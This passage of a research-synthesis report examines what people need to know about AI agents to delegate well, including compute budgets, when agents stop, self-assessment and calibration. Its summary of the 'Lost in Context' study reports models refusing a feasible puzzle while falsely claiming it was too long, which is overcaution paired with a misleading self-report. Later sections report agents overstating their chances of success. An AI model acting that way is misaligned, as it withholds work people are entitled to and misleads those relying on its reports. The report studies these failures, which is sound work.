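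The box game gives some experimental support for this. Workers improved as they learned where Marvin failed, and those who received the incompatible update recovered after a period of disruption. But the game made learning easy, because workers saw their earnings after each choice and only two or three features of a box determined whether Marvin would fail. Bansal and colleagues report that people find it harder to learn where a system fails when its errors depend on more features or are partly random. The limits of a language model that succeeds on one run and fails on the next are harder to learn than Marvin's.

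Qi and Wang argue that mistaken beliefs about AI will often survive experience. People use one model for many kinds of work, so its success at one is weak evidence of how it will do at another, and developers may replace the model within months. People also tend to find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. This should preserve distrust more than overconfidence, because a worker who relies on the AI too much will see it fail, while one who ignores it may never learn that it would have succeeded.

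Even direct experience can leave people with the wrong impression. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the programmers still believed the tools had saved them time. The tools have since improved, but the programmers misjudged their own working time, which they might have been expected to judge well. Experience can also make people too cautious. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), also cited by Qi and Wang, people became more reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when it did better than a human forecaster.

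The response-time studies show little about whether people learn how delay relates to quality. Each person in the experiment by Tan and colleagues had the same delay on every task, so nobody could compare fast answers with slow ones and find that the delay made no difference to quality. Outside the lab, a user could make that comparison by checking enough answers, but she would have to start again whenever the operator changed the servers, the stored answers or the model's token budget.

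## What a human-compatible model of a machine agent must include

A machine's delays and isolated successes are poor guides to what it will do next. A person who relies on a machine needs a *human-compatible model* of it, meaning a partner model that she can keep in mind and use, and that predicts the machine well enough for her to cooperate with it. It is hard to decide how much this model should include. Each extra fact about the machine may improve her predictions, but she has to learn it, remember it and apply it while she works.

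### How good the model has to be

The purpose of the model is to improve the person's decisions, so the test of a model is how those decisions turn out. Let $Y$ be what the machine will actually do, $d_m$ the decision she makes with model $m$, and $L(Y, d_m)$ the resulting loss. The best model is the one with the lowest total

$$\mathbb{E}[L(Y, d_m)] + C(m),$$

where $C(m)$ is the cost to her of using the model. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, judge AI advice by an expected loss like the first term. The second term extends the test to a person whose own time is limited.

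Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of short tasks but only 30% of long ones, which often exhaust its token budget. A person has equal numbers of both. Each success saves her an hour and each failure wastes one. If she knows only that the agent succeeds 60% of the time, she will delegate everything and gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 hours per task. If she knows about the budget, she will delegate only the short tasks, which gain her 0.8 hours each, or 0.4 hours per task averaged over all her tasks.

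| What she knows about the agent | What she delegates | Hours gained per task |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 60% of the time | Everything | 0.2 |
| Its budget is too small for most long tasks | Short tasks | 0.4 |
| Exactly which tasks it will complete | Those tasks | 0.6 |

Knowing about the budget is therefore worth up to 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, per task. If she needs ten hours to learn how the budget works, she recovers that time after 50 tasks. A perfect simulation of the agent would put her in the last row of the table. But if each simulation took her half an hour, she would keep only 0.1 hours per task, less than she gets from the crude average. A perfect simulation that nobody can run fails the test completely because it never informs a decision.

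The 12 minutes are an upper limit because people can misapply what they know. Amin and colleagues separate the value of information from the penalty for using it badly, and show that the penalty can exceed the value. If the person in the example misjudges a task's length with probability $e$, she gains $0.4 - 0.6e$ hours per task. If she misjudges more than a third of the tasks, she would gain more by ignoring the budget and delegating everything.

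### Seven components

This report synthesizes the seven components below from the evidence in the preceding sections; they are not an established framework. Each is included because a person whose model of the agent lacks it will make a particular kind of wrong prediction.

The model must first include the agent's *goal*. Suppose the operator has told the delivery program to avoid toll roads, and the driver doesn't know this. She will think its round takes 64 minutes because it planned too briefly, and she will predict a shorter round if it plans for eight minutes, but the program will return the same one.

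A person whose model of the agent leaves out its *compute budget* will expect the same quality from two seconds of planning as from eight minutes. For language models the difference can be very large. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.5, answering without step-by-step reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes, although the uncertainty runs from under a minute to about an hour. Someone who knew the model only from long agent runs would probably expect it to handle much longer tasks. The budget also affects how an agent fails. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that a response under a token cap can be correct, incorrect or incomplete. A person who counts incomplete answers as incorrect will attribute them to gaps in the model's knowledge and wrongly expect the same failures under a higher cap.

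A person working with an agent needs to know how it searches as well as its compute budget, because she can't predict much about where it will fail from the budget alone. If a delivery program stops searching after three turnings but she assumes its mistakes are random slips, she will wrongly expect it to find any road that saves a lot of time.

A person's model of an agent must also include when the agent stops, because a long run may mean steady progress or none. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compared 230 software tasks that all eight of its models solved with 100 that none of them solved. Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens on the unsolved tasks, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. In the most expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A person who takes a long run as a sign of progress will therefore be too optimistic,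 especially with a model like Kimi-K2.

An agent can also stop too early. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. The hardest version had 12 disks and required 4,095 moves, which fitted within the models' token limits. Some models nevertheless abandoned the task and wrote that it was too long to complete. Such refusals accounted for 73% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% of those of DeepSeek R1, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A person who believed the stated reason would expect a higher token limit to help, even though the existing limit was already high enough.

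Igbinedion and colleagues call this behaviour "context anxiety" and trace it partly to poor estimates of token use. Models that showed it overestimated their use by about 24%, and the others underestimated theirs by 19%. But the researchers asked for the estimates after each attempt, so the results don't show that a wrong estimate made a model stop. Further training on successful solutions that contained no such statements more than halved the behaviour, which is stronger evidence that the models had the ability.

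Stopping is one of several ways an agent can limit its own work. Foster groups it with calling in a supervisor and handing work to another agent, since all three are choices about how to spend limited resources, including human attention.

The model must also include *what the agent assumes about the person*. A cook who says "tomato" may expect a pragmatic assistant to check whether she wants salad, when it is already certain that she wants soup. The model must also cover *how well the agent knows its own limits*. A person who overestimates this will expect a warning before the agent fails, and will take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

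The last component is *how all this changes with an update or a larger budget*. Without it, a person keeps trusting the machine wherever the old version was reliable, and she may miss an improvement. Suppose a larger budget raised the success rate on long tasks in the delegation example from 30% to 70%. She could then gain 0.6 hours per task by delegating everything, but if she relied on her old model, she would still gain only 0.4. Critch and Krueger suggest that such predictions could also help people keep control of machines that remain useful, by restricting computation based on an upper limit on what machines could do with a given amount of it.

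Besides these components, the model must include the agent's information, which a person would need to know about even if the agent had unlimited compute. Suppose a test result raises the probability of a disease from 50% to 80%. A doctor reads the result, and an AI system that has read the same result also reports 80%. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate to 94%, although she has learned nothing new. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and show that it can lead a person to make worse decisions with an AI system's help than without it.

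### Learning a partner's limits by watching it

One way to build such a model is to watch the machine work with somebody else. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this idea in simulation on robots with physical faults, such as a joint that moves too slowly. An algorithm, rather than a person, inferred the robots' limits.

A helper robot watched a faulty robot and a second robot carry an object together. It knew their goal and saw both robots' movements, but it didn't know what the fault was. It then took the second robot's place and had to help the faulty robot carry an object around obstacles, which required different movements.

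The algorithm had a list of 172 to 2,665 possible limits, depending on the setting. It estimated how well each limit explained the observed movements of both robots and updated its belief by Bayes' rule. In the two more complex settings, it used neural networks to make this estimate because an exact calculation would have taken too long. The helper then planned a route using only movements that its partner could probably make. The table compares how often it succeeded on the new tasks with the results of helpers that had other information.

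| What the helper used | Rod in two dimensions | Two fixed robot arms | Two arms on moving bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's true limits | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Limits inferred from eight demonstrations | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| Limits inferred by an earlier method | 55.6% | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| No information about limits | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |
| A copy of the demonstrated behaviour | 0% | 0% | 0% |

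The second robot's movements were valuable evidence. If the faulty robot never makes a certain movement, it may be unable to, or the task may not require it. Its partner's efforts to compensate can help show which explanation is right. In the setting with fixed arms, using both robots' movements roughly halved the algorithm's error compared with using only the faulty robot's. A person who watches a coworker work with an AI agent might similarly learn a lot from the coworker's corrections, though Ye and colleagues did not study this.

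The algorithm also knew things that a person would not, namely the robots' goals, the rule by which they chose their actions, and the full list of possible limits. Without this information, it would face the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that many combinations of goal and limit fit the same behaviour. A compute budget may also be harder to learn this way than a damaged joint, because an operator can change the budget between the demonstration and the next task.

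### Requirements for a thought partner

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, use the term *thought partner* for a machine that reasons together with a person instead of serving only as a tool. They set out three requirements, phrased from the person's side:

1. "You understand me." The machine takes account of the person's goals, plans, limited resources and beliefs, including false ones.
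2. "I understand you." The machine acts in ways that the person can follow, and communicates in a way that she finds intuitive.
3. "We understand the world." The machine's knowledge is accurate, and both partners work with a shared picture of the task.

Collins and colleagues base their argument for these requirements on research on human thinking and on examples, but they do not test the requirements together in an experiment. A human-compatible model would help meet the second requirement, which does not specify what the person has to know about the machine. The seven components are one possible answer.

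Meeting the first requirement can also help with the second. Collins and colleagues describe WatChat, a system for programmers surprised by a program's behavior. It infers which misconception would explain the surprise, then writes an explanation that corrects it. A delivery program could explain its own limits the same way. If the driver complained about a 64-minute round, the program could infer that she thought it had searched every order of stops, and explain that it had only two seconds to search.

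Collins and colleagues also distinguish between a machine that people can understand and one that resembles a person. They warn that a human-like machine may lead people to see intentions behind its responses where there are none. A driver who thinks a navigation system gave a bad route because it was tired, as a human colleague might be, will wrongly expect better routes after it rests.

The machine can also display information that the person would otherwise have to remember. In an essay on designing AI for collaboration, Unger and Narayanan call for "white box" agents that reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties. Such a display could reduce the effort of using a model if it is quick to read and shows how the agent actually reached its answer. The thinking panels in the experiment by Cox and colleagues do not meet the second condition, because a separate request produced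 them. Unger and Narayanan think the main obstacle is a shortage of training data. Software projects keep public records of every intermediate step, but law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable.

### Whether a track record is enough

A driver who has followed 200 rounds from the same program may not need a model of how it works, as long as the tasks, budget and software stay the same. A record that separates short tasks from long ones would give her the 90% and 30% in the delegation example without any explanation, and it would take little effort to use.

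A user who estimates an agent's success rate from past attempts needs many more attempts when conditions vary. Four kinds of task, three lengths, three budgets and two software versions make 72 combinations. Trying each one 20 times would take 1,440 tasks, and where the true success rate was 50%, her estimate would still have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If she instead knows roughly how many tokens each kind of task needs, she can compare this with the budget and predict the result for a combination she has never seen.

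Experience can transfer badly to new conditions, as it did for the helper that copied past behaviour in the robot study. On tasks without obstacles, it succeeded 67% of the time in two settings and 22% in the third, but it never succeeded once there were obstacles. This is an extreme case, since a person who consults a track record can adapt more than a robot that reproduces movements. She still needs some idea of why the machine succeeded in the past to judge whether it will succeed under new conditions. The record can help her check that idea, because a run of unexpected failures may be the first sign that the machine has been updated.

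### Whether present systems are too irregular

Even someone who wants a model of language-model agents may doubt that they behave regularly enough for a simple one. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* seems to support this doubt. It reports thirtyfold differences in token use between runs, and 6.7% of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

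The factor of 30 is an extreme case. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The models also ranked similarly by token use on the tasks they all solved and the tasks none of them solved. Heavy token use therefore seems to be a stable trait of a model, and a person could learn to expect it.

The person delegating doesn't need to predict every run. In the delegation example, she never knows which short tasks will fail, but knowing about the budget still doubles her gain. Even if she misjudged the length of one task in four, she would gain 0.25 hours per task, compared with 0.2 if she delegated everything.

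Irregularity is a bigger problem when failures waste more time. If each failure wasted ten hours instead of one, she would lose 0.1 hours on average by delegating a short task, despite the 90% success rate. She should then delegate nothing unless she can tell in advance which short tasks will fail, or catch the failures before they do damage. If she can't observe any difference between the failures and the successes, no simple model of the agent will help her.

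Theories of joint work do not yet fully account for machines that are more reliable in some parts of a task than in others. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) models how a person and a machine can divide a search, but assumes that the machine is equally capable throughout. It names uneven reliability as the most valuable extension, because the designer would then have to work out when the person should act and when she should delegate.

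### Whether an agent can report its own limits

Recent evidence suggests that agents often answer wrongly when asked about their own limits, although asking would be the easiest way to learn them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave language models nearly the same choice as the person in the delegation example. Each model received nine programming contracts in sequence and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

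All the models overestimated their chances of completing contracts, even after seeing themselves fail. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, but it became no better at estimating which contracts it could complete. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so most of the loss came from inaccurate estimates.

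Newer agents have the same problem on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model, which could read the files but not run tests, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. In one version, the researchers told this copy to look for bugs in the finished work before estimating.

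The table also shows how well the estimates separated successes from failures, measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Separation, estimate before the attempt | 62% | 53% | 64% |
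| Separation, estimate after the attempt | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| Separation, after looking for bugs | 55% | 57% | 64% |

These scores are uncertain by 12 points or more in either direction, so the differences between the last three rows may be due to chance. But reading the finished work clearly did not make the estimates much more informative. Estimates made during the attempt were little better. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by similar amounts whether the run eventually succeeded or failed.

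A person can correct simple overconfidence. If she trusted GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of 73% and delegated every task, she would lose 0.3 hours per task at the delegation example's payoffs. By comparing enough estimates with results, she could learn to read 73% as 35%. Kaddour and colleagues found that this kind of statistical correction made GPT's estimates much more accurate on average than telling it to look for bugs did. But she still couldn't tell which tasks will succeed, because the model gives similar estimates for tasks that succeed and tasks that fail.

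Asking several models does not easily solve the problem either. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

An agent's confidence may be more useful for comparing tasks than for judging a single attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that a small untrained model's confidence in its first steps separated easier tasks from harder ones fairly well, scoring about 83%. But at the start of an attempt, its confidence was no better than chance at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that stated confidence scored only 48.5% on the same kind of measure for long tasks in an airline setting.

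The timing of an agent's stated confidence also matters. *Last Step Matters* (2026) followed agents through long research tasks and found that they often abandoned one line of search for another. The agents' stated confidence became much more informative after the final change of direction. Someone watching a live run can't be sure whether a change is the last, so she may not know when to start believing the agent.

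Agents also misjudge how long they take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long. In 11 pairs of tasks where the one that sounded harder was actually quicker, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice. A model has little basis for an estimate because its running time depends on hardware and network delays that aren't described in its prompt. For elapsed time and tokens already used, a person should read the operator's log instead of asking the agent.

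Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may estimate their limits more accurately. Standard tests would often not show such an improvement. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most ability tests measure whether an agent succeeds but not whether it signals that failure is likely.

Training can improve self-assessment. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to choose, before answering, between solving a problem themselves and passing it to a stronger system. Their choices improved without reducing their ability to solve problems, and this improvement partly carried over to other subjects. But the same training can change what a model can do, so its self-assessments have to reflect those changes. A person who has learned how far to trust an agent's reports would need to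 compare them with results again after each such update.
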